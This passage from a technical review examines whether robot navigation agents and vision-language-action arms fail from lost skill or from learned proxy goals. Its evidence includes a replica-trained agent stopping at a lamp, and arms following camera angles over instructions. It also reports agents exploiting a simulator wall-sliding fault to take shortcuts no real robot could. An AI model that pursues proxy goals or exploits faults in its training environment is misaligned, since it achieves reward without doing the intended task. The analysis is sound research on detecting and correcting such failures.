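The replica agent failed in 4 of 15 trials even without disturbances, so a single failure after a disturbance means little. If the disturbances had made no difference and the trials were independent, the chance of its five failures in a row would be (4/15)⁵, or about one in 700. Rearranging the apartment therefore almost certainly harmed the agent's performance, but the data are too limited to tell how much any particular change contributed.

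The camera test provides firmer evidence because it used 15 trials per agent. The researchers trained the agents with a tall field of view and tested them with a narrower one. The replica agent's success rate dropped sharply, while the agent trained in varied copies was largely unaffected. Nothing in the apartment had moved, so the replica agent must have depended on details of how the rooms looked through the training camera. The drop seems to be a loss of skill and gives no sign that the agent had learned a wrong goal.

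### The stop at the lamp

The most revealing failure came after the researchers pushed the dining furniture towards the wall. The replica agent was looking for the television but chose "done" when it saw the lamp. The lamp was next to the television in the replica, and Deitke and colleagues think the agent had probably memorized this.

Their explanation is consistent with the agent having learned a proxy goal. The two objects stood together in every episode of the replica training, so the share of distinguishing levels was zero. The scene also never changed, so it lacked the diversity that lowers the mutual information between a cue and the target. Here the agent ended its search at an object that had always accompanied the target, whereas in its four failures in the undisturbed apartment it had searched until time ran out.

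But Deitke and colleagues describe a change to the dining furniture and don't mention separating the lamp from the television. If the two were still side by side, a robot that stopped at the lamp was nearly in the right place and may have stopped too soon. It may instead have memorized a series of views and stopped when it reached one that used to come at the end of the route. Or it may have been looking for the television and mistaken the lamp for it in an unfamiliar view. A single trial is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

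The trial with the moved vase is ambiguous for a different reason. Deitke and colleagues say the agent failed because it had memorized where every target was. If it went to the vase's old position and chose "done" there, it was competently pursuing a location, and this was goal misgeneralization. If it found no vase and wandered until time ran out, it may have lacked the ability to search. They report that it failed but not what it did. They also say that clutter and shifted chairs kept the agent from moving around and exploring effectively, which is a capability failure.

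To rule out a capability failure in the lamp case, an experimenter would need three sets of trials. The first would move only the lamp to another room. The second would move the lamp and the television together to a new place. If the robot found them there, it could still search and navigate a changed apartment, so its stops at the lamp in the first set would be hard to attribute to lost skill. The third would remove the lamp. If the robot then found the television, it could still recognize it, and its earlier stops at the lamp would look more like a preference.

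Each physical trial took 5 to 20 minutes, so 15 trials of one arrangement would take at most five hours. If the replica consists of separate models, the same test would take almost no time in simulation and would avoid confounding from real light and camera noise.

Shah and colleagues' stricter definition of goal misgeneralization requires that quick retraining could correct the agent. The replica agent plausibly meets this requirement, because the agent trained in varied copies started from the same network and did learn to find the television. Nobody retrained the replica agent to check.

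### The television never moved

The rearrangements were a weaker test of the goal learned by the agent trained in varied copies than they appear. The target that moved was a vase, and this agent had seen vases in a thousand different arrangements during training. The television always stood opposite the sofa in those copies. An agent that had learned to drive to that spot and choose "done" would have passed every television trial, with or without clutter, moved chairs and people.

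Deitke and colleagues describe the television as an object whose location an agent can learn. Their experiment does not show whether the agent used that location as a first guess or had adopted it as its goal. It does suggest that randomizing small objects kept the agent from relying on their positions, as the theory predicts.

The comparison also changes many things at once. The replica is one scene with fixed lighting, materials and furniture, while the varied copies change all three and are more numerous. Either the moving vases or the changing wallpaper could have made the agent robust. To find out which, the researchers would have had to train one more agent in the hand-built replica with only its textures randomized, and another with only its small objects moved. They also built a replica of just one apartment, so it is unclear whether the result would hold in a home where, say, the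 target stood alone.

Another complication is that all the agents had already trained in 10,000 ProcTHOR houses, and the varied copies come from the same generator and object library. Training in the copies may have preserved general habits that the replica training erased. Deitke and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth of its earlier value so that the agents would not forget their skills. If the replica agent did come to pursue the lamp, a final stage of training in one apartment was enough to override what it had learned about televisions in thousands of houses. That would be some evidence against the idea, suggested by the maze experiments, that an earlier goal persists through later training.

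### Twins and cousins for robot arms

Researchers have repeated the comparison with robot arms, which take less time per trial. In *Automated Creation of Digital Cousins for Robust Policy Learning*, Dai, Wong and colleagues (2024) call an exact replica a digital twin. A digital cousin is a varied copy, a virtual object or scene that works in much the same way as the real one without matching it exactly. The cousin of a kitchen cabinet has a similar arrangement of doors and handles, but may differ in proportions and detail. To create cousins, their software identifies each object in a single photograph and picks the most similar models from a library.

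In the physical test, a robot arm had to open the door of an IKEA cabinet. It had learned by imitating scripted demonstrations in simulation, with no practice on the real cabinet.

| Training cabinets | Success in simulation (50 trials) | Success on the real cabinet (20 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact twin | 100% | 25% |
| Exact twin with more varied positions and sizes | 70% | 55% |
| Cousins | 94% | 90% |
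| Twin and cousins | 92% | 95% |

The robot arm trained on the exact digital twin never failed in simulation, but it failed in 15 of 20 trials on the real cabinet that the twin copied. Randomizing the twin's position and size more widely helped, but less than training on cousins, which are varied copies of the cabinet. Training on the twin and the cousins together produced one more success in 20 trials than training on the cousins alone.

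This looks like a capability failure. The arm received only a cloud of points marking the surfaces of the cabinet and its own gripper, with the background removed, so it had no colours, lamps or walls to follow. There was only one cabinet to open, and it had the same shape as the twin, so no cue that had indicated the goal in training became misleading. Dai and colleagues suspect errors in the 3D model and the depth measurements, and an arm trained on a single exact shape would have had little practice tolerating such errors.

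In simulation, they could also vary how closely a new cabinet resembled the original. The table gives average success rates, in percent, for opening a door. The arms in the last row trained on every suitable cabinet in the library's three closest categories, which amounts to randomizing the cabinet with little regard to the real one.

| Training cabinets | Original | Close cousin | Slightly more distant cousin | Much less similar cabinet |
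|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact twin | 90 | 82 | 68 | 63 |
| Eight cousins | 93 | 93 | 93 | 75 |
| All suitable cabinets | 78 | 81 | 78 | 63 |

Training on eight cousins worked at least as well as training on the twin for the original cabinet, and better everywhere else. Training on unrestricted variety worked worse than training on the twin for the original. All arms learned from 10,000 demonstrations, so wider variety meant fewer demonstrations of each cabinet. Luck in training also played a part. On a similar task with drawers, two of the six arms trained on all suitable cabinets hardly ever opened the original's drawer, which pulled the average for all six down to 43 percent. The other four averaged 62 percent.

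*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to longer tasks. Its system builds a twin of a tabletop scene from a video, then varies the objects, their layout or the task. An image generator varies an object by redrawing one part of it, such as a handle, and another model turns the new picture into a 3D shape. The researchers trained robot arms either on the twin's objects alone or on those objects and nine variants of them. They tested each arm on the real objects they had reconstructed and on real objects it had never trained on. Each cell of the table gives the real-world success rate in percent, first for training on the twin alone and then for training with variants.

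| Robot and task | Reconstructed objects | New objects |
|---|---|---|
| Two arms: put a pot on a stove | 91 → 99 | 14 → 64 |
| Two arms: stack dishes | 39 → 43 | 21 → 42 |
| Two arms: throw away trash | 0 → 28 | 2 → 8 |
| One arm: stack dishes | 88 → 96 | 88 → 100 |
| One arm: store a marker in a drawer | 4 → 20 | 4 → 4 |
| One arm: throw away trash | 0 → 20 | 0 → 8 |

Training on variants raised the average success rate from 37 to 51 percent on the reconstructed objects and from about 22 to 38 percent on new ones. The limits of training on an exact twin were clearest with the pot. The robot trained only on the twin moved the original pot in 91 percent of trials, but a new pot in only 14 percent. Ranawaka and colleagues had randomized materials and camera positions in all training, including training on the twin alone, but this had not prepared the robot for a pot of another shape.

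The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Each supposedly comes from 25 trials, but most of the two-armed robot's results, such as 39 and 91 percent, can't come from 25 pass-or-fail trials. They may include partial credit or average several runs. More variants did not always help. The two-armed robot's success with new pots was 38 percent with one variant, 16 percent with three and 64 percent with nine.

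Changing the layout had a large effect on the one-armed robot, though only in simulation. After training on the twin's layout, it stacked dishes in 80 percent of trials in that layout and 28 percent in new ones. Training with varied layouts raised these figures to 88 and 64 percent. On average, varied layouts produced a gain of 21 points and additional tasks a gain of 40 points. The tables show that these gains came from simulated trials, although the abstract presents them as real-world results.

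Neither robot-arm study tested what goal the robot had learned. A robot that fails to lift a new pot may be unable to grip it, or may have learned to look for the particular pot used in training. Putting both pots on the table and recording which one the robot reached for would have helped distinguish these explanations.

Ranawaka and colleagues also used twins to test policies trained elsewhere. Across seven tasks, success in the twin and in reality had an average correlation of 0.91, although three tasks compared only three policies. This makes a twin useful for predicting success in the scene it copies. It would predict a lamp-seeking robot's success equally well, and could reveal the robot's wrong goal only after someone edited the twin.

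### Photorealistic copies of the robot's workplace

An exact replica no longer takes five days to build. In *EmbodiedSplat*, Chhablani, Ye and colleagues (2025) filmed rooms at a university with an iPhone for 20 to 30 minutes each, fitted a Gaussian splat to the images and converted it to a mesh. They trained agents directly in this mesh, where nothing can move. They contrast their method with *Phone2Proc* because they made no variations of the room.

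The task was image-goal navigation, in which the robot receives a photograph taken at the goal and has to stop within a metre of that point. Some agents had first trained in 800 scanned buildings from Habitat-Matterport 3D, and others in 134 HSSD houses. Further training in the scanned room raised real-world success by 20 percentage points for the first group and 40 for the second.

Without that extra step, agents from the 800 scanned buildings did well in small unfamiliar rooms and less well in large ones. In simulation, they succeeded in 85 and 88 percent of trials in two conference rooms, but only 53 percent in a classroom and 50 percent in a lounge. Further training mostly closed such gaps. In six other rooms, it raised simulated success rates from a range of 16 to 90 percent to a range of 84 to 100 percent. These trials used the same scans in which the agents had just trained, so the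 results reflect familiarity with the rooms and don't show how the agents would do if the rooms were rearranged.

Chhablani and colleagues also trained agents from scratch in a single scan. These agents reached 74 percent in the simulated lounge and nearly 100 percent in several other rooms. The paper is inconsistent about how they performed on a real robot. The main text of *EmbodiedSplat* describes "reasonable real-world performance", but its supplement says that such policies "fail to generalize to real-world settings" and attributes this to lighting, sensor noise and imprecise movement, all of which would affect skill.

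The supplement also sorts 100 simulated trials in the lounge by how they ended, which most navigation studies don't do. The agent had trained only in other buildings. In one version of the scan, it succeeded 55 times, ran out of steps 19 times, and stopped too early 26 times. In five of those early stops, it was looking at something similar to the goal. The same count for agents trained in the lounge itself, before and after someone moved the furniture, would be much more informative than another success rate.

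Each trial in these experiments had a different goal position and photograph, so an agent could not succeed by always driving to one spot. But Chhablani and colleagues did not separate the goal from its surroundings, and it is hard to see how they could have. If the photograph shows a television and a lamp, going to the place with the lamp is a correct way to do the task.

In *ReaDy-Go*, Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2026) kept the reconstructed place fixed and added moving people. They made Gaussian splats of an outdoor area, a lobby and a library from videos of about six minutes each. They then inserted splats of walking humans and trained a small network to imitate a planner that steered around them. The network was tested on a real robot with ten trials per setting, and succeeded in 29 of 30 trials without people in the way and 24 of 30 with them.

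A comparison method used the same places, human paths and planner, but represented the people as less realistic computer models. It succeeded in 25 of 30 trials without people and 16 of 30 with them. Both networks had practised with the same variety of movement, so the more realistic appearance of the people probably explains the difference in their results. Realism can therefore improve a skill such as avoiding collisions even when it adds no new situations.

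Yoo and colleagues also trained one network on all three places and tested it in a fourth that was not used in training. It succeeded in 7 of 10 trials without people and 5 of 10 with them, and took about twice as long as the specialized networks had in their own places. Performance dropped, as expected, but the fourth place may have been harder, and the study tested no other method there.

The goal in *ReaDy-Go* is a pair of coordinates, which the robot tracks by counting the turns of its wheels. These coordinates also change from trial to trial. There is no object at the goal, such as a lamp, that the robot could follow instead.

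## Simulator faults that navigation agents exploit

Reconstructions copy correlations from a real home, but they also contain cues that the home lacks. These cues come from the scanning equipment, the software that builds the surfaces, or the rules for moving the simulated robot. An agent can learn to rely on them in training and then lack them when it controls a physical robot.

### What scans lose and add

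Depth cameras often fail on glass, glossy surfaces and thin objects, leaving holes in depth images at places such as windows, shiny table tops, glossy cabinets and thin parts of chairs (*Deep Depth Completion of a Single RGB-D Image*, 2018). Reconstruction from ordinary photographs has similar trouble. *BlendedMVS* (2019), a collection of such reconstructions, reports failing to rebuild a reflective pond and a thin key ring. A switched-off television and a slim lamp stand are likely to cause the same problems.

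Holes also change where a robot can go and what it can see. *Habitat* (2019), which introduced a widely used navigation simulator, explains that a crack in a scanned floor can split one walkable area into two. Its team rated the 571 Gibson scans by hand and used only the 106 good ones. Ramakrishnan, Gokaslan and colleagues (2021), in *Habitat-Matterport 3D Dataset (HM3D)*, measured defects by placing a virtual camera at every metre of floor and pointing it in four directions. They counted a view as defective if more than 5 percent of its pixels were black or had no depth. Of their 1,000 buildings, 560 had defects in fewer than 5 percent of views, compared with 175 Gibson buildings. They warn that an agent trained on defective scans may be able to see through holes in walls.

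The software used to make a mesh also affects how often agents succeed. Chhablani and colleagues made two meshes of the same lounge, one from a Gaussian splat and one with a commercial scanning app. An agent that had never trained there succeeded in 50 percent of trials in the splat mesh and 76 percent in the app mesh. In a classroom, it did better in the splat mesh, with 53 percent against 42 percent. They kept only video frames with little blur, since blurred frames produce a blurred splat.

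Collision surfaces also contain errors. Miao and colleagues point out that some objects in the Matterport3D scans have unclear boundaries and merge with each other. Their own scenes avoid this by using solid shapes, but an overly simple shape might block the space under a table where a real robot could drive.

Making objects movable creates another defect. No camera captures the patch of table under a vase, so removing the vase with software leaves a hole with broken edges. *ObjectSplat* (2026) describes a method that fills such holes by extending the surrounding surface. The usual image scores don't measure the quality of the repair, because researchers calculate them with the objects in their original places, where they cover it.

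### When a defect becomes a proxy goal

Suppose every television in a set of scans has a ragged dark patch for a screen. A robot that learns to stop at ragged dark patches earns full reward in training. A real home has no such patches, so the robot searches until time runs out. This looks like a capability failure, although the robot may still navigate well. To detect the wrong goal, researchers would have to test the robot in simulation, with a ragged patch in one room and a clean model of a television in another.

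Editing a scan can create a proxy in a similar way. Engineers might move the lamp to a random room in every copy to stop the robot from relying on it. If they leave the television in place and don't repair the surface where the lamp stood, every copy has a hole beside the television. The robot could then learn to stop at the hole. None of the navigation studies discussed here tested for proxies of this kind, so how often agents learn them is unknown.

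Other defects would affect only skill. A robot that can often see the television through a hole in the wall gets little practice at searching behind doors. In a real home it would look for the right object but search badly, which is a capability failure.

### Sliding along walls

The best-documented fault concerns how a simulated robot moves. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested whether results in a scanned room predict results in the real one. They placed cardboard boxes in a 6.5 by 10 metre laboratory in three different arrangements and scanned the room each time. Nine agents, all trained in scans of other buildings, then had to reach given coordinates, both in the laboratory scans and on a small wheeled robot in the laboratory itself. The 405 physical trials took about 40 hours.

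Across the nine agents, the correlation between simulated and real performance was 0.603 for SPL but only 0.18 for success. Nearly all the agents succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success on the robot varied widely.

One cause was that the Habitat simulator let an agent slide along an obstacle after hitting it, while the real robot stopped on contact. When an agent drove into a wall at an angle and slid, the simulator recorded a straight line between its old and new positions, even if that line cut through the wall. The agents learned to use this to take shortcuts that no physical robot could take.

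Kadian and colleagues fixed the problem without retraining any agent by turning off sliding in the test simulator and setting its simulated motor noise to zero. The correlation rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL. These figures are probably a little too high, because the researchers picked the best of 22 combinations of settings using the same nine agents. Deleting 5 percent of the triangles in the scan's mesh lowered the correlation by 23 percent, so the quality of the scan also mattered.

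They write that agents exploiting sliding "fail disastrously in the real world", but their results are milder. The three agents trained with sliding had a real-world SPL of 0.58 to 0.64, while the six trained without it ranged from 0.33 to 0.74. The two groups also trained with different amounts of motor noise, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sliding. The laboratory may have been too easy to expose the problem. In a larger set of scanned buildings, turning off sliding cut the three agents' average SPL from 0.61 to 0.34.

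In training, the agents exploited the fault to reach the intended coordinates by a route the designers hadn't intended. This was neither goal misgeneralization nor a capability failure, because the agents were still in their training setting and reached those coordinates. On a robot, it could have become either, depending on what the agents did when sliding stopped working.

*What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf, 2025) provides the best evidence on this, though only from simulation. The agents had to find the place where a photograph was taken. One type used a small network that learned everything from reward. The other used a larger network already trained to estimate the relative positions of two cameras from their images. The table gives success rates in percent.

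| Training | Test | Small network | Pretrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| With sliding | With sliding | 83.6 | 90.5 |
| With sliding | Without sliding | 54.6 | 59.5 |
| With sliding, then without | Without sliding | 65.7 | 79.6 |
| Without sliding | Without sliding | 31.7 | 81.7 |

When agents trained with sliding had to move without it, they mostly failed by running out of time. Most of these time-outs happened far from the goal, with the agent stuck against an obstacle. This is a capability failure, because the agents had lost a way of moving and showed no sign of trying to reach somewhere other than the goal.

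The small network did better in tests without sliding if it had trained with sliding. Monaci and colleagues suggest that an agent trained without sliding keeps getting stuck and rarely sees the goal, so it learns little about recognizing it. An unrealistic rule can therefore help an agent learn a skill that it keeps under realistic rules.

The small network trained without sliding stopped in the wrong place in most of its trials. Because the agent had never learned the task well, its wrong stops don't suggest a proxy goal as they normally would.

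### Simpler physics and better transfer

Unrealistic motion can cause failures, but Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethinking Sim2Real* that less realistic physics worked better for walking robots. They trained agents for three four-legged robots (A1, AlienGo and Spot) in two simulators, Habitat and iGibson. With detailed physics, the simulator calculated the forces on the robot's legs 240 times a second. With simple motion, it placed the robot where its commanded speed would take it, or left it in place if it would hit something. Both versions used scans of real buildings, so the lower fidelity was in the physics, not the images.

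They then tested the agents on a physical Spot in an office lobby not used in training. Each row of the table covers 15 physical trials, from three training runs and five routes. A near-collision means the robot came within 20 centimetres of an obstacle.

| Training | Success in the scanned lobby | Success in the real lobby | Commands per trial | Near-collisions per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat, detailed physics | 60% | 40% | 107.9 | 41.2 |
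| iGibson, detailed physics | 20% | 67% | 76.8 | 12.9 |
| Habitat, simple motion | 93% | 100% | 26.4 | 3.1 |

Truong and colleagues give two reasons why agents trained with simple motion did better than those trained with detailed physics. Simple motion is much faster to simulate, so those agents got about ten times as much practice (500 million steps against 50 million) in less than half the time. The other agents also adapted to the peculiarities of one physics simulation. For example, A1 agents trained with Habitat's detailed physics succeeded in 49.8 percent of trials there but in only 22.3 percent with iGibson's. How much each reason contributed is unknown, because the study never compared agents with equal practice.

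The agents trained with detailed physics moved slowly and often got stuck around obstacles, which are capability failures. Their goal was a pair of coordinates, and no object could serve as a proxy for it.

Simulator accuracy can still help. Truong and colleagues measured how much Spot's actual speed differed from its commanded speed and added random errors of that size to the simple simulator. Path efficiency (SPL) in the real lobby rose from about 83 to 88 or 89. They also say that tasks such as handling objects with fingers need accurate physics.

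### Measuring the robot or randomizing the simulator

Engineers with limited time on a physical robot can use that time to measure the robot's properties, or skip the measurements and randomize those properties in training. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, compared the two approaches on a simulated pendulum, using a second simulator with a hidden mass and length in place of the real robot. They varied the number of measurement runs and the width of the randomization, with ten training runs for each combination.

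Scores closer to zero were better. An agent trained on the engineers' initial guess scored −771. The score improved to about −420 with five measurement runs and −344 with ten, and further measurement added little. An agent trained on values randomized over the whole plausible range, which included the true values, scored −749. When any measurements were available, randomizing widely around the estimate made agents significantly worse, though some of them may have needed longer training.

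This seems to conflict with the cabinet experiment by Dai and colleagues, where varied copies beat the exact twin. The results probably differ because no single corrected number would remove the errors in the cabinet's twin. In the pendulum study, the training simulator used the same equations as the "real" one, so two correct numbers made it perfect. Rizvi and Tomar say their result is not evidence for measurement when the simulator's structure is wrong. Wall sliding is a structural error. No value for the robot's mass would have corrected it, so Kadian and colleagues had to change the rule itself.

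The pendulum also had only one goal, so the study shows which method preserves skill. Measuring the lamp's exact position would not separate it from the television. Engineers therefore have good reason to measure how the robot moves and to randomize objects that could be proxies for the goal.

### What realistic images can fix

For robot arms, differences in appearance can matter more than differences in physics. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Gaussian-splat copies of six real scenes to test vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that map camera images and a written instruction to movements. In an experiment with one policy and three tasks, performance fell by about 25 percent when the policy controlled a real arm but received simulated images. Performance did not fall when the policy received real images and only the arm's movement was simulated.

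Although the copies looked realistic, the policies' simulated scores were too weakly related to their real scores to rank the policies without further training. Jain and colleagues suspect that small differences, such as missing shadows between objects, were the cause. They therefore trained each policy briefly on a mixture that included about 350 simulated demonstrations from 15 other scenes. After that, the correlation between simulated and real scores averaged 0.9 across the six scenes, with a low of 0.81. Correlation with RoboArena, a large set of real-world tests, was 0.98. Even scenes without textures then predicted real scores fairly well, though splats did best. For navigation, Chhablani and colleagues report correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 in their scanned rooms.

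Like the twins that Ranawaka and colleagues used for testing, these copies predict whether a robot will succeed, but not what goal it is pursuing. But the objects in PolaRiS are separate models, so researchers could rearrange them to test whether the robot is pursuing a proxy. The scoring already checks whether the arm reaches towards the right object, such as scissors it has to put in a container. If the arm reaches for a different object, recording which one would provide evidence about its goal.

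More accurate images and surfaces can also remove proxies that the scan created, such as the ragged patch in place of a television screen. But they would not have prevented wall sliding, which Kadian and colleagues fixed without changing the scan, and they can't separate objects that stand together in the real home.

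## Robot arms: which cues control the action

Realistic training data does not guarantee that a robot learns the right goal. Recordings of physical robots contain no scan defects or simulated physics, but policies trained on them can still fail to follow instructions in new scenes. Xing and colleagues tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, the largest open collection of such recordings, which holds more than a million episodes from many laboratories. In simulation, they told each policy to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part of the collection. All three picked up a coke can instead, a task that appears only in another part.

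The arms kept their skill, since picking up a can takes a well-aimed grasp. The intended goal was to do what the instruction named, but the policies apparently pursued a proxy goal of doing whatever the training data usually showed in similar-looking scenes. This fits the definition of goal misgeneralization, except that the policies learned by imitating demonstrations rather than from reward. Xing and colleagues offer the case as an illustration, without trial counts, and acknowledge that they did not identify which visual features triggered the wrong task.

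### How real recordings tie tasks to places

Open X-Embodiment makes this proxy easy to learn. Most of its component datasets contain fewer than ten different instructions, and only 165 of the 182,158 instructions occur in more than one dataset. Images from different laboratories also hardly overlap, so a policy can tell from the background or camera angle which laboratory a scene comes from, and therefore which few tasks to expect.

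Unplanned correlations also arise within a single laboratory. In one set of recordings from Berkeley, the background changed as people moved around the room, and Xing and colleagues found that these changes coincided with switches between tasks.

### When the camera angle overrides the instruction

Xing and colleagues tested a single cue by fine-tuning π0, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence that was pretrained on large collections of robot data. They used a physical arm and two cameras, and every demonstration had a bag of tissues and a bag of snacks on the table. In 20 demonstrations the arm put the tissues on a plate, and π0 received only the left camera's images. In another 20 the arm moved the snacks, and π0 received only the right camera's images.

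The researchers then showed π0 the left camera's view and asked for the snacks, or showed it the other view and asked for the other bag. These are distinguishing situations because the instruction calls for one bag and the camera angle suggests the other. The arm completed the instructed task in only 20 percent of trials.

People watched the videos and judged what the arm was trying to do. They scored a trial 1 if the arm clearly went for the bag that matched the camera, 0.5 if its aim was unclear, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction. The average score was 0.6. Because a failed attempt at the right bag also scores 0, this measure separates the arm's goal from its skill much better than a success rate does. But it relies on human judgement and only ten trials per condition.

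A larger experiment used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In each of ten tasks, the arm had to put a bowl on a red plate, and the instruction specified where the bowl was, such as in the top drawer. Xing and colleagues built two data sets, with 200 demonstrations per task. One paired some bowl positions with one range of camera angles, and the other paired different positions with a different range. For testing, they swapped the pairings, so the arm's cameras showed bowl positions from one data set at the other's angles.

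The three models trained were π0, MiniVLA (a smaller vision-language-action model), and Diffusion Policy, which receives images but no instructions. When the two data sets each had little variety and were far apart, all three models relied entirely on the camera angle and never succeeded in the swapped tests. Widening the range of angles within each data set, or moving the two ranges closer together, reduced this reliance and brought some success. Adding bowl positions also helped the two models that received instructions, but not Diffusion Policy.

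The shortcut weakened before success appeared. At some levels of variety, an arm had stopped following the camera angle but still couldn't put the bowl on the plate. Its success rate was zero both before and after this change, so only the videos revealed it. (The researchers chose the camera ranges to capture this transition, so the experiment doesn't tell engineers how much variety their own data need.)

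These failures are less clearly goal misgeneralization than the ones with the two bags. The scene contained only one bowl, so an arm that followed the camera angle reached for an empty spot. It may have been pursuing a location, like the mouse that ran to the corner without the cheese, or replaying a memorized movement. In the two-bag test, both bags were on the table, so the arm could carry out the other task from start to finish.

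### When variety helped and when it hurt

In another LIBERO experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera angles from two to ten, giving each of the ten tasks its own angle, and MiniVLA's success in the swapped tests fell to zero. The images were more varied, but the angle now identified the task exactly, whereas each of the original two angles had been shared by five tasks. The normalized mutual information between angle and task rose from 0.46 to 1. Engineers could make the same mistake with varied copies of a home if, for example, their software chose a new wallpaper each time it moved the television and always paired that wallpaper with that position.

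Adding a third object worked much better. Xing and colleagues recorded demonstrations with it from both cameras and added them to the data for the two bags. The table gives the average shortcut score and π0's success rate at fetching a bag seen from the unfamiliar camera angle.

| Training data for π0 | Shortcut score | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Two bags, one camera each | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object, from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
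| With computer-generated views from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

Even with the third object, π0 never trained on the snacks from the left camera. The left camera's view was now paired with two different tasks, though, so π0 needed the instruction to choose between them. It then used the instruction for the bags as well. The extra demonstrations also gave it more training data, which may explain part of the gain in success but would not obviously stop it from reaching for the wrong bag.

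An image model produced the computer-generated views by redrawing each picture as the other camera would have seen it. In another experiment, software swapped the objects in the recorded images. The original demonstrations showed a banana from the left camera on a yellow tablecloth and a watermelon from the right camera with no tablecloth. Only one fruit was present at a time, so π0 never had to choose between them. Its shortcut score was 0.8 when both fruits were on the table and the pairing was swapped. Training on edited images lowered this to 0.25. In a simulated version with tasks from Open X-Embodiment, the same kind of editing lowered the score only from 1.0 to 0.68. Editing recordings can therefore break some correlations without collecting new data, but the results vary a lot.

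### Different networks, same demonstrations

The training data don't fully determine which cue a policy follows. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) repeated the camera experiment with two LIBERO tasks and a wider range of models. They recorded a shortcut whenever the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong bowl position than to the right one. They also developed a training method, task scrubbing, to make policies rely more on instructions. The table gives percentages before and after scrubbing at the largest difference in camera angle, averaged over three training runs. SmolVLA-V1 is SmolVLA with an older vision-language network.

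| Model | Success, swapped angles | Followed the camera angle | Success, familiar angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10 → 73 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 74 |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 4 → 64 | 45 → 0 | 37 → 66 |
| MiniVLA | 0 → 26 | 100 → 0 | 50 → 44 |
| π0 | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 | 70 → 69 |
| π0.5 | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 | 66 → 45 |

Before scrubbing, π0 and SmolVLA succeeded in only 0 and 10 percent of trials with swapped angles. The success rates alone don't show that they failed in different ways. π0 went to the position that matched the camera angle in 99 percent of trials. SmolVLA never did, so its failures look like lost skill. MiniVLA changed from the first kind of failure to the second. After scrubbing, it never followed the camera angle but still failed in about three quarters of trials.

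Scrubbing adds a small classifier that tries to work out the task from the image features alone. The classifier trains to guess correctly, while the part of the network that produces the image features trains to make it guess wrongly. The total training loss is

L = L_action + w · L_task,

where L_action measures how far the policy's movements differ from the demonstrations, L_task measures the classifier's errors, and w sets the strength of the added term. When the training signal from L_task reaches the image features, the software reverses its sign.

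Scrubbing does not erase the camera angle from the features, since a new classifier could still identify the task from them after training. Gerigk and colleagues conclude that scrubbing keeps changing how the features encode the task during training. This makes the image an unreliable cue, so the policy learns to depend on the instruction, which stays the same.

They also traced how images come to outweigh instructions inside these networks. For a test with swapped cues, let h be the network's internal state just before it produces a movement. Let c_task be the average state in training examples of the instructed task, and c_cue the average in examples that share the visual cue. Their measure is

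m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖.

The measure equals 1 if the state matches the examples with the same cue and −1 if the state matches those with the same task. Across 21 combinations of model and camera distance, the measure had a rank correlation of 0.83 with how often the arm followed the cue.

The researchers then blocked the action part of the network from reading either the image or the instruction, one layer at a time. In every model they examined this way, the image pushed the internal state towards the cue in early layers. In SmolVLA, the instruction pushed it back in later layers. In models prone to shortcuts, this correction was weak or went the wrong way.

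A simpler explanation is that a typical model receives only a few dozen pieces of text but hundreds or thousands of pieces of image. This may contribute, but reducing attention to the image was not enough to fix π0. When Gerigk and colleagues penalized that attention, their measure of the instruction's influence rose above 90 percent, yet π0 still followed the camera angle in 68 percent of swapped trials.

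Scrubbing also worked on a physical robot. In training, a purple cup always went to the left with a blue towel in the background, and a green cup went to the right without the towel. When these cues were swapped, SmolVLA-V1 followed them in every trial before scrubbing and followed the instruction in every trial afterwards. Each version was trained only once, so luck could have contributed, but it is unlikely to explain so large a change.

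The method has two practical weaknesses. It is unreliable for π0.5. In LIBERO, it succeeded in two training runs, but in a third the policy still followed the camera angle about 90 percent of the time. The researchers also chose w partly by its results on the swapped tests, and an engineer who didn't suspect a particular cue would have no such tests. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) describes another method that reshapes a network's internal features, and reports smaller drops in performance when the camera, lighting or background changes.

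### Old tasks under new instructions

A policy can also fail to follow instructions when the scene and camera are the same as in training. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, wrote instructions for 50 new tasks that the arm could do in LIBERO scenes. They counted how often each policy completed the new task and how often it completed the one it had learned in that scene.

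| Policy | New task, as instructed | Old task from training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

This is the clearest evidence of goal misgeneralization in robot arms, because the policies completed a different task 79 percent of the time, a rate that random movement would not produce.

In one group of scenes, Fang and colleagues removed the object that the old task involved. The equivalent for the replica agent would be taking away the lamp. Average success at the new tasks rose from 20 to 40 percent, so the policies had the skill for many tasks they had failed, and the familiar object had drawn them away. They still failed 60 percent of the time, and lost skill is a more likely cause of those failures because the old object was gone.

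A correction applied while the robot is running suggests the same mixture. It compares the movement a policy produces from the image and instruction with the movement it produces from the image alone, then exaggerates the difference. For π0.5, this reduced completion of old tasks from 60.9 to 36.2 percent but raised completion of new tasks only from 13.2 to 21.7 percent. In most of the trials where the arm stopped completing the old task, it did not complete the new one either.

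Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of a common task in each scene and varied the number for the rarer tasks. On a physical arm, across four rare tasks, it succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of them, 8 of 40 with one of each, and 22 of 40 with two of each. π0.5 therefore seems to meet Shah and colleagues' condition that a little tuning could correct the model.

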